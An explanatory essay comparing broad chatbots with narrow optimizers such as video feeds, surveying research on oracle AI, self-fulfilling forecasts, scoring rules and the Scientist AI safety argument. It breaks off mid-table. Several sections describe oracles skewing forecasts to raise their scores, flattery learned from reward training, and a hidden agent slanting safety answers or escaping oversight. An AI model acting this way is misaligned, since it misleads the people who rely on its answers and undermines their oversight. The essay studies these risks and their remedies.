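# The dangers of broad AI without agency and of narrow AI that optimizes hard

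## Breadth, agency and capability as separate properties

A general chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, from tax law to virology, but its answers have no further effect until a person reads them and acts on them. A video feed has a much narrower job, which is to pick the clip a viewer sees next. It does this without anyone approving its choices, and its operator has built it to pick whatever will keep that viewer watching longest.

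A chatbot can explain to a would-be poisoner what he could not have worked out alone, or talk an honest user into a false belief. A feed can fill someone's evening with material that holds their attention but that they would, on reflection, rather have skipped. The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes both dangers in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a 2025 essay on AI policy. He writes that someone who wants a chemical weapon today needs the money to hire a team of chemists and must then persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A highly capable AI system that is also highly loyal to its user could replace that team. He also expects feeds to move on to AI-generated material that companies tailor to each person's compulsions.

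Talk of "powerful AI" conflates these dangers, which three terms help to distinguish. Generality, or breadth, is the range of domains in which a system has usable knowledge and skill. Capability is how well it performs within that range. Agency means selecting actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and it comes in degrees. A capable chatbot that only answers questions is, at least roughly, a broad non-agentic system, because it has wide knowledge but pursues no goal of its own. A recommendation feed is a narrow optimizer, which strongly maximizes one measure within one domain. A general agent is capable and broad, and also pursues goals through actions.

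An AI system can have great breadth and little capability, or the reverse. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a taxonomy by Morris and colleagues that scores the two separately. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, rates as "virtuoso" (the 99th percentile of skilled adults) but is entirely narrow. The general chatbots of 2024 rated only as "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, across a very wide range of tasks. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but the two properties are still distinct. However, Morris and colleagues count a task towards a system's breadth only if its performance on that task reaches some threshold, so how broad a system is depends on the threshold chosen, and a higher one makes every system narrower.

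A system trained on a narrow task can still have broad abilities. Some people call language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, narrow AI because they learn largely by predicting text. Aguirre (2025) replies in *Keep the Future Human* that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting system is surprisingly general.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that the field has no consensus on how to define agency. The disagreement matters because some definitions include breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list four properties of an agent: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (having a causal effect on its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. On their account, a system becomes more agentic simply by covering more subjects, which makes it hard even to ask what a broad system without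 agency would do. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead looks for a conception of agency independent of intelligence. It proposes three dimensions: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences from task to task, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its initial approach fails. Comparing chatbots with feeds requires a definition of this second kind, which leaves out breadth and competence.

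### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. They start from decision theory, where a rational agent has beliefs about what its actions would lead to and preferences among the results, and picks the action with the highest expected value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

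Here $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability it gives to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the value it places on that outcome. Real systems only approximate this, and Bengio and colleagues do not require more. Of their three parts, affordances correspond to $A$, goal-directedness to $U$, and intelligence to the quality of $P$ and of the search for a good action.

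Affordances are the actions open to a system and the channels through which it can affect the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no way to act. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) restate the scheme using machines as examples. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

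Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because its workings favour winning over losing. A neural network that proposes a move instantly, without visible deliberation, still counts because training has built a kind of implicit planning into it. The same goes for a feed whose code contains nothing that looks like a plan. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with a classifier trained with log likelihood, which sorts inputs into classes and is scored in training by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. They say such a classifier is not goal-directed. It does have a preference if its developers place double weight on one class.

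A small change in the training score can introduce a preference into a classifier's output. Suppose that a spot on a scan is a tumour with probability $p$ and the classifier reports $q$. Its expected score is $p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is highest when $q = p$, so the classifier does best by reporting the true probability. If tumours are given double weight, the expected score becomes $2p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is highest when $q = 2p/(1+p)$. A spot with a 30% chance of being a tumour then gets a report of about 46%. The output now reflects someone's decision that missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. This is goal-directedness in a rather thin sense, since the classifier still takes no account of what its report will cause anyone to do.

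Intelligence, the remaining part, covers knowledge, memory and reasoning, and includes both breadth and capability. For Bengio and colleagues, confining a system's knowledge to one domain, as with a self-driving car, restricts its intelligence and therefore its agency. Separating breadth from capability is clearer. In the formula, breadth is how many kinds of outcome $P$ covers, and capability is mostly how accurate $P$ is. An ideal question-answering system then has a $P$ that covers nearly everything and no $U$. A video recommendation system has a sharp $U$ and a $P$ that covers little beyond what a viewer will do next. Neither has all three parts in strong form, which matters because Bengio and colleagues hold that losing control of a system requires all three.

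### Aguirre's three circles

Aguirre draws a similar scheme as three overlapping circles for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks people should refuse to build AI in the area where all three overlap. In March 2025 he considered that combination, at high levels, still unique to humans.

His terms roughly match the ones above. His "intelligence" is close to capability. His "autonomy" overlaps with agency, but it measures how little outside input a system needs, not whether the system pursues a goal. The chatbot is general and capable but waits for a user, and the feed is autonomous and capable but does only one thing, so each sits where two circles overlap.

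Aguirre reserves the label "least problematic" for systems with only one of the three properties. His examples are an auction bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (capable, narrow and very controllable). Systems with two of the properties have wider uses and higher risk, he writes, and will take major efforts to manage. He still wants people to build many of them, including "smart and general passive 'oracles'", which only answer questions. He compares such tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous, but in a different way from a pet tiger.

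AlphaGo shows that the boundaries of the circles are not sharp. It selects every move itself during a game, which could fairly be called autonomy. Aguirre classifies it as having capability alone, presumably because its moves change nothing except a Go board and a person can always end the match. A feed is harder to exempt from the autonomy label because it runs unattended and its choices affect people. Capability takes both the feed and the chatbot out of the least problematic class. Without it, the chatbot would be Aguirre's small language model and the feed would be little more than his bidding bot.

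### Four kinds of system

Setting capability aside, breadth and agency give four combinations.

| | Little or no agency | Substantial agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of protein molecules; an image classifier | AlphaGo; a Waymo self-driving car; a feed that maximizes watch time; a pricing algorithm |
| **Broad** | A language model trained only to predict text; approximately, a chatbot that only answers | A language model that operates a browser and other software, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use |

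AlphaFold, in the top left cell, performs its task far better than people can, but it is narrow and has no goal in the outside world. Someone could misuse it, but only for work involving molecules. It shows that a system can be highly capable without being broad or agentic.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score AI systems on scales from 0 to 5. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy and 2 for goal complexity, while ChatGPT-3.5, the plain chatbot of 2022, gets 2, 2 and 3. The chatbot scores higher on two of the three, even without counting generality. Efficacy depends partly on how consequential a system's surroundings are, and a chatbot's words reach people while AlphaGo's moves stay inside a game. Goal complexity reflects the complicated requests the chatbot can handle, but those goals belong to its users. These scores don't contradict the table, because neither scale measures how hard a system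 pushes towards an outcome of its own. The table's columns are meant to track that, and AlphaGo clearly pushes harder than the chatbot.

The same scores show how easily a model can move from one category to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use has the same generality score as ChatGPT-3.5 but scores one level higher on each of the other three scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that these scores change when developers add tools, memory or reasoning, even if the base model stays the same.

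### Why today's chatbots are mixed cases

The chatbot's place in the table is approximate because companies make chatbots using two quite different kinds of training.

In pretraining, developers run a model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The log-likelihood classifier is trained the same way, on a much smaller scale. The text already exists and predictions can't change it, so the score doesn't depend on any effect a prediction might have on the world.

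In the reward-based training that follows, the model writes whole replies, human raters or other AI systems judge them, and reinforcement learning (adjusting a system so that it collects more reward) makes highly rated kinds of reply more frequent. The score now depends on the reply's effect on whoever judges it, so a flattering answer can beat a true one that disappoints the rater. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio and Fornasiere work on non-agentic systems, describes training pressure towards telling users what they want to hear. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, a model trained this way has acquired some goal-directedness, because its training favours one outcome, approval, over another. Fornasiere and colleagues require that no training signal for the predictor they want to build carry information about the consequences of its predictions, a property they call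 consequence invariance, which would rule out this kind of training.

Even a model that has only been pretrained has some agency in use. People write to persuade, bargain and get their way, and a model that predicts their writing learns those patterns too. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if the prompt sets up a goal, the model will often continue as a person with that goal would. The model starts to work as an agent when someone adds a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out what it proposes.

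Reward-based training probably adds little agency to a chatbot when raters judge single replies, since approval of one reply is a target only a few seconds ahead. Other rewards could be more worrying. If a company trained its chatbot on how long customers keep chatting, the chatbot would combine the feed's objective with a general model's breadth. Aguirre thinks the market will probably move in this direction, with AI helpers replacing search engines and feeds as the place where companies persuade their customers and make money from them.

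### Five questions about harm

A system's hazard profile, which consists of the answers to five questions, describes how the system would hurt people. Its cell in the table does not provide this information.

A harmful goal may come from a user with bad intentions, an operator who chose a poor measure (usually meaning no harm), or the system itself. Aguirre notes that developers train a Go program's goal into it, that a chatbot takes its goal for a given task from the user, and that a system can also develop goals only loosely related to its training.

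Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them. When a system only advises, a person decides whether to act on the advice and can prevent harm by declining, unless that person intends the harm or has been misled by the advice.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that specialized systems are unlikely to cause trouble across many sectors at once, while general ones may carry risks from one sector to another. That is right about subject matter, but a system that handles a narrow range of things, such as a feed, can still have an enormous audience. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also observe that building a system into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply increases its effect on the world.

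When a system has a simple goal, a tester can easily check whether it did what its operator asked. A feed designed to increase watch time passes this test if watch time goes up, even if it harms viewers. That harm can be hard to notice, because the operator sees good figures and each viewer sees only their own screen. When someone misuses a chatbot, the company can in principle inspect the conversation, unless the person is running a copy at home.

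These systems differ in who can stop them. An operator can change what a feed maximizes if it is willing to give up the revenue. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its own website, but once it has published the model itself, others can keep using it and, as Aguirre warns, can usually remove the safety measures. The worst case for a general agent is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it.

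## How a system that only answers questions could steer events

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Like an agent, a tool would work out which action best achieves some aim, but it would show its user the result and the alternatives instead of acting. His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it, but lets the driver decide whether to follow it. He thought much more advanced software could work the same way.

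Yudkowsky answered the next month in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*. He argued that drivers can judge a route at a glance because they want something simple from it. A plan for curing a disease or reforming an economy has far more consequences than anyone could read through. The system must choose which consequences to show, and it can't choose well without knowing what the reader cares about. Deciding what to display therefore raises the same difficulty as giving a machine the right aims.

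*Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling a question-answering oracle, from sealing it off physically to shaping its motives. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. An oracle is useless unless someone reads its answers and acts on them, so however well it is sealed off, it can still affect the world through that reader.

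In the formula for a rational agent given earlier, the set of actions $A$ can be the set of possible answers. An oracle that chooses among answers based on what each one would cause is steering events. It may not need to lie or argue to do this (how well chatbots persuade people is a separate, experimental question). Rewarding an oracle only for accuracy can be enough to make it steer events.

### Forecasts that come true because someone announced them

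A scoring rule converts a forecast and an outcome into a grade. The rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected grade can do no better than to report her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error is a standard example. A forecaster who reports probability $p$ gets an error of $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not. If the event's true probability is $q$, her expected error is

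$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

She has no control over $q(1-q)$, which measures how unpredictable the event is. The best she can do is to report $p = q$.

This reasoning assumes that $q$ stays the same whatever she announces. When a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, however, depositors read it and some of them withdraw their money. Researchers call predictions of this kind performative. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if it is still correct once people have reacted to it:

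$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{answer } p) = p$$

A question can have several self-consistent answers. Suppose that a published forecast of 40% worries a few depositors and leaves the chance of a bank run at exactly 40%, while a forecast of 97% starts a panic that makes a run 97% likely. The newspaper could print either number and be right. Since $p$ equals $q$ in both cases, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for the 40% forecast and 0.029 for the 97% forecast. The error is lower for the 97% forecast because near-certain events are easier to predict. An oracle selected for accuracy will therefore give the 97% forecast, even though no one gave it the aim of ruining the bank.

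The same incentive could protect the bank. If the lower self-consistent forecast were 2%, its expected error would be about 0.020, and the oracle would announce that forecast instead. The scoring rule rewards predictable outcomes, whether they are good or bad. As the worst case, Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

None of this follows merely from training a system to predict, because a score on historical data, as in pretraining, can't reward influence over outcomes. Hudson lists four ways the problem could still arise:

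- The model searches over possible answers and picks the one with the best expected score, either because its developers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Some other selection pressure favours the models whose forecasts turn out best. Developers might train many versions and keep the most accurate, or customers might do the selecting by buying from the company with the best record. No model has to calculate its own influence for this to happen.
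- A model trained only on the past generalizes badly, and goes on maximizing its score after deployment, when its answers do affect outcomes.
- Developers create powerful models through some process other than gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which they train today's neural networks.

The last of these is more of an open category than a mechanism, but the other three are fairly concrete.

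It is hard to tell from a model's training whether it does any of this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists what a pretrained language model might be internally, from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent that maximizes its long-run predictive accuracy. The paper mostly assumes a myopic predictor, which makes each output the best prediction it can and does not shape early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Myopia would stop an oracle from simplifying the world ahead of next year's questions, but it would not obviously prevent the bank run, which involves only one announcement and its score.

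### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be

Both of the newspaper's forecasts were self-consistent, meaning that they were true once published. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that the best-scoring forecast is often not self-consistent. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a case with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. They also show that if outcomes depend on forecasts in a smooth, randomly chosen way, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not self-consistent unless it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

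Squared error shows why. Let $f(p)$ be the event's probability after someone announces $p$. The expected error is now

$$(p-f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p))$$

The forecaster can accept a small inaccuracy, which increases the first part, in exchange for a more predictable event, which reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the inaccuracy of the best forecast (as long as that forecast is neither 0 nor 1):

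$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability equals the forecast's influence multiplied by its distance from 50%. Suppose that adding ten points to a forecast adds two points to the event's true probability, so that $f' = 0.2$, and that 80% is the self-consistent forecast. The best-scoring forecast is then 90%, which raises the true probability only to 82%. The expected error falls from 0.16 to 0.154, so misleading everyone by eight points improves the forecaster's score slightly.

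In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, but the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is that a run is certain. Announcing it makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%.

The inaccuracy also has a proven upper limit. When forecasts on a yes-or-no question are scored by squared error, the limit is half the maximum influence, so a maximum influence of 0.2 permits an error of at most ten percentage points. This is reassuring for questions that forecasts hardly affect, but much less so for elections, financial panics or wars, which a trusted oracle could influence a great deal.

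For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistency as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that any such rule must make the stakes much higher for some forecasts than for others. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% but only a few cents for accuracy near 50%, and an AI model trained this way might predict poorly where the stakes were low. If several forecasts are self-consistent, these rules also create an incentive to pick the highest or the lowest. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

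To estimate typical errors, they simulated random worlds with five possible outcomes, where the probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. Across 948 worlds, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. Real reactions to forecasts are rarely linear, so this shows only that the errors can be large enough to matter.

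A more promising approach is to change what the training optimizes. Developers can adjust the forecast while treating the observed outcomes as fixed, publish the new forecast, observe the outcomes again and repeat. No step rewards the model for moving the outcomes, and under suitable conditions the process settles on a self-consistent forecast. If there are several, accidents such as the starting point determine which one it reaches, so the bank might still suffer its run by chance, but not because the training optimized for it.

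### Making predictors compete

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask what would happen under each action the reader might take. A forecast affects events through the reader's reaction, so a forecast that already specifies the reaction cannot fulfil itself, though it can still affect which action the reader takes.

Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision maker chooses between two actions, one with a 50% chance of producing the desired outcome and the other with a 25% chance. The forecaster gets a logarithmic score, like the tumour classifier described earlier. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the better action and the expected score is about −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 20% chance of success, the decision maker takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to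 about −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision maker will take the best action.

Hudson shows that two or more forecasters can escape this result if they compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others:

$$S_i = s(p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_j)$$

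Here $s$ is an ordinary strictly proper score and $n$ is the number of forecasters. If the decision maker takes an action whose result is easy to predict, every forecaster's accuracy improves and the improvements cancel out. A forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than its rivals.

The decision maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement, and one that works is to believe the most favourable forecast for each action and then take the action that looks best. If one forecaster exaggerates the merits of a bad action, a rival can report the truth about it and collect points when the decision maker takes it. If a forecaster understates the merits of the best action, a rival can describe it accurately and get it chosen. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it. He also proves that, among scoring rules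 that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters symmetrically, only zero-sum rules have this property, so developers are unlikely to choose one by accident.

He tested the idea in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded the models for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate about actions in general, and the benefit to the user stopped growing early. When models competed under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and benefit kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that models had already learned. When the two competing predictions differed, competition removed it faster than training in which manipulation was not rewarded.

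The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information. Real systems often would not, although the experiment with differing predictions suggests that the method may still work. The actions must also be described in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about nearby restaurants without saying what she would order at each, so a forecaster can still influence her choice of dish. Changing the scoring also would not correct a system that has come to pursue something other than its score.

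### Asking about a world in which nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed cutting the link between the answer and the event. In their design, a random device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone can read it. Only in those cases does the oracle receive a score, from an automatic process that compares the erased answer with what actually happened. If $E$ is the erasure event and $S$ a proper scoring rule, the oracle's expected score is

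$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\left[S(p,\text{outcome}) \mid E\right]$$

When $E$ occurs, nobody has seen $p$, so $p$ has no effect on the outcome. The best answer is therefore the true probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast, and the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers when they do see it. This design is called a counterfactual oracle. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds one with a related technique. A learning system models a world that deliberately differs from the real one, and the machine picks the output that would be best in that world.

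Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer describes a world where nobody reads it, and anyone reading it is not in that world. He is criticizing a more recent suggestion from Bengio, Fornasiere and others to ask an oracle only what would happen if its answer had no effect, but the objection applies equally to erasure. If the newspaper's oracle estimates a 20% chance of a run assuming the paper prints nothing, and the paper then prints that estimate, the real chance could be very different.

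How much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. A counterfactual oracle can tell a flood agency deciding whether to issue a warning what would happen without one. An investor who wants to know how a market will move after everyone has seen the forecast needs an answer that takes the forecast's effect into account.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig worries about the discretion an oracle has when a question has several self-consistent answers, each of which would prove true if given. Whatever picks among them has some power over events, and a capable system might learn to use that power for its own ends. He does not object to the influence itself, since people consult an oracle so that its answers can inform what they do.

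He imagines a founder who asks the system how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will see the answer too, and it will affect both her effort and their funding. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 would make that number her actual chance of success. Announcing 0.8 would also be accurate, but unstable, because a slight deviation would move her chance towards 0.1 or 0.9. Squared error gives no reason to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, since both have an expected error of 0.09. Some other feature of the system would have to determine which one it announces, and therefore how likely the founder is to succeed.

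Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set $C$ of probabilities instead of a single number. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success after the oracle reports $C$. He requires that

$$C = \{\,f(C') : C' \subseteq C\,\}$$

The smaller sets $C'$ represent the ways a reader might narrow the answer down before acting on it. The answer must contain exactly the numbers that some such reading would bring about. Many sets can satisfy this condition, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. The oracle must report that smallest set, so it has no choice of answer.

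The calculation starts from the founder's chance if the oracle gave no answer, which Heitzig sets at 0.4. If she heard 0.4, her chance would fall to about 0.31, and hearing a lower number would reduce it further, towards 0.1. Adding each new result to the set eventually gives every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points up to 0.40. If a range never provoked a more extreme reaction than the individual numbers in it, an oracle restricted to reporting intervals would give a simpler answer, the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.4.

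This removes the system's discretion, but the founder hears only pessimistic numbers and never learns that a forecast of 0.9 would also have come true. Heitzig offers a second version that includes every self-consistent forecast, but in this example it reports everything from 0.10 to 0.90, which is hardly useful. The designer who chooses between the versions therefore decides what the founder hears. This is an improvement because the designer chooses in advance and in the open, but the choice is still not neutral. The calculation also depends on estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody ever made, and Heitzig leaves open how to check those estimates.

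### The formal safety argument for Scientist AI

The remedies so far change how people score or question an oracle. Earlier work on oracles often asked how to contain a powerful system that already existed. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) focus more on how a predictor might acquire aims during training. They want to train one that is very unlikely to develop any preferences about the world.

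Their design, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of explanations of the world and weighing each by how well it accounts for a fixed body of data. A scaffold decides which of the predictor's answers to release.

The argument begins with how developers label the training data. Most text records what somebody claimed, which may be false, so Bengio and colleagues would rewrite a line from the Flat Earth Society's website to say that the society claimed it in 2025. They would enter only direct measurements, executed computations and proven results as facts. During training, the predictor must also estimate whether each claim is true, as part of explaining why somebody made it. A user can then ask whether a claim is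 true and get the predictor's own estimate, whereas an ordinary language model might imitate what people usually say. Threats, flattery and statements of ambition in the data likewise become evidence about the people who wrote them, and the predictor has no reason to adopt them.

The training process must then have the consequence invariance introduced earlier. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but developers may not use those effects to adjust it or even to choose between saved versions. If they later observe what its answers led to, they may use those observations only in the dataset for a future training run.

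The scaffold handles self-fulfilling forecasts by choosing among the self-consistent ones using explicit criteria, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. For the bank, it would presumably release the 40% forecast. This still steers events, but people can audit the criteria. Heitzig suggests replacing this step with his smallest set, which would involve no judgement about outcomes.

Bengio and colleagues also express consequence invariance mathematically. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them must make no difference to training. They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, with odds that depend on the announced forecast. A predictor that treats left and right alike cannot steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because by symmetry it would have to steer it equally towards −5. It could still steer the marker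 towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge that the protection therefore covers only outcomes with an equally likely counterpart.

#### From rare failures to a bound

Even with a harmless objective, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define "dangerous" in terms of a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail uses the predictor itself to estimate how much each answer would raise the odds of that event, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor is dangerous if, even with this guardrail, it raises the odds of the event by more than an agreed amount compared with a system that never answers.

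They argue that such predictors are rare because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and the harmful event is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose that harming each user takes 100 conversational turns that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, for a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10000}$, or $10^{-20000}$.

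The theorem itself does not assume independence. It groups predictors into bands with similar training loss, meaning a similar overall distance from the correct posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's internal numbers are random. Let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At every stage of training,

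$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

The proof is that the dangerous share within each band is at most $C \times R$, so the average over all bands is too. If one predictor in a million were initially dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a thousand. We can expect $C$ to be small because, under consequence invariance, training contains no signal that favours the dangerous predictors.

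#### How far the assumptions hold

The argument depends on $C$ and $R$, and Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute either directly. Experimenters could disprove a claimed value of $R$ by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The most important band is also the hardest to sample, because a network with random internal numbers almost never predicts as well as a trained one. This makes it difficult to say what share of the exceptions would be dangerous.

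The mental-health example may greatly understate the probability of danger. A neural network uses the same internal machinery for similar questions, so its errors tend to occur together. If the predictor underestimated how much harm gradual flattery can do, that mistake could lower its risk estimate on all 10,000 turns. The probability might then be closer to 1%, the chance of one error, than to $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues stress that the calculation, which assumes independent errors, is only illustrative, but they do not yet have an estimate of $R$ for any realistic case.

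Something like an agent could also form inside the network and give plausible explanations while slanting its answers on safety questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor has to state its reasoning as explicit claims and assign a probability to each, so training penalizes inconsistent explanations. They concede that this check might miss beliefs the network cannot put into words.

Consequence invariance is a rule for developers, and it may be hard to follow outside a laboratory. A company breaks the rule if it trains several predictors, releases them and keeps the one whose forecasts proved most accurate, because some of those forecasts may have come true partly because they were made. Customers who switch to the predictor with the best record create the same selection effect, even if no developer intends it. Commercial pressure to turn tools into agents adds to the difficulty.

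Bengio and colleagues also provide no complete algorithm for the labelling step, only a specification of what it must achieve. They do not plan to start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to train the predictor from scratch on relabelled data. They also have to assume that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor were perfect, but many answers that each add an acceptable risk could still add up to an unacceptable total.

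The argument covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden aims. It excludes deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. It does not yet address what happens when several predictors interact. The guarantee does not cover a would-be poisoner who asks an honest predictor whether a recipe would work. The guardrail might withhold the answer, but if it didn't, the predictor's accuracy would make the answer more useful to him.

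## How a narrow optimizer damages what its measure leaves out

A company that runs a feed builds it largely out of predictors, shows people the results, and adjusts the system towards whatever kept them clicking or watching. This adjustment breaks the Scientist AI proposal's rule of consequence invariance. Clicks and watch time leave out much of what viewers care about, so a feed that maximizes them can sacrifice those things. It can also change the viewers themselves so that they click more.

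### How a feed picks the next item

A large video service has too many clips to evaluate each time someone opens the app, so fast, rough filters first cut the catalogue to perhaps a few hundred candidates. These include new clips from accounts the viewer follows and clips that similar viewers watched to the end.

Slower models then estimate how this viewer would respond to each candidate. The system combines their estimates into one score, using weights that the company has chosen. A simple version is

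$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{click}) + w_2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{minutes watched}] + w_3 P(\text{like}) - w_4 P(\text{hide})$$

Suppose clip A has a 40% chance of a click and an expected watch time of two minutes, while clip B has a 25% chance and five minutes. If we ignore likes and hides and count a click as 1 point and a minute as 0.1, B scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. If a minute counts for only 0.02, A scores higher, 0.44 to 0.35. The predictions are the same in both cases, so what the viewer sees depends on the weights.

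The service logs the viewer's response and regularly retrains its models on the log. The log covers only items the feed showed, so earlier selections shape later ones. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how even a temporary promotion can change a feed after the promotion ends, because the system has learned from how users responded to it.

### Where the agency lies

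The prediction models have little agency. A model that estimates the probability of a click is like the tumour classifier before anyone gave tumours double weight. The system becomes goal-directed when its predictions are weighted and it picks the item with the highest score. Even then, many rankers pick whatever looks best for the next item, without calculating what the viewer will be doing in a month.

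The company does care whether people return next month. Its engineers test each new version of the feed on a random sample of users for days or weeks, and keep it if people come back more often than with the current one. After hundreds of these tests, the feed may be very good at forming habits, although no model in it calculated how a clip affects a habit. Hudson described the same kind of selection pressure among forecasters. The feed's agency belongs to the whole system of models, weights, tests and engineers, so someone who inspected only the models would miss most of it.

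Reinforcement learning can build the longer-term goal into the recommender, which then treats a series of recommendations somewhat like moves in a game and learns which ones lead to the most total reward. *RecoMind* (2025) presents a method for doing this over a single session. It explains that rankers trained only to predict immediate responses produce good short-term results, but their recommendations can become repetitive and narrow. It also describes the switch to reinforcement learning as costly and risky, so its method lets companies reuse their existing prediction models as a simulated audience for training. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) already described long-term optimization as a growing trend, with notable work led by YouTube and Meta. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of any particular feed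 works this way.

### Neglect

Suppose that the makers of a video can divide ten units of effort between making it appealing and making it accurate, and that its value to the viewer is

$$V = \ln(\text{appeal}) + \ln(\text{accuracy}), \qquad \text{appeal} + \text{accuracy} = 10$$

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of either quality is worth less than the one before, and running out of either is disastrous. The feed rewards videos only for their appeal, which is all it measures.

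| Appeal | Accuracy | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
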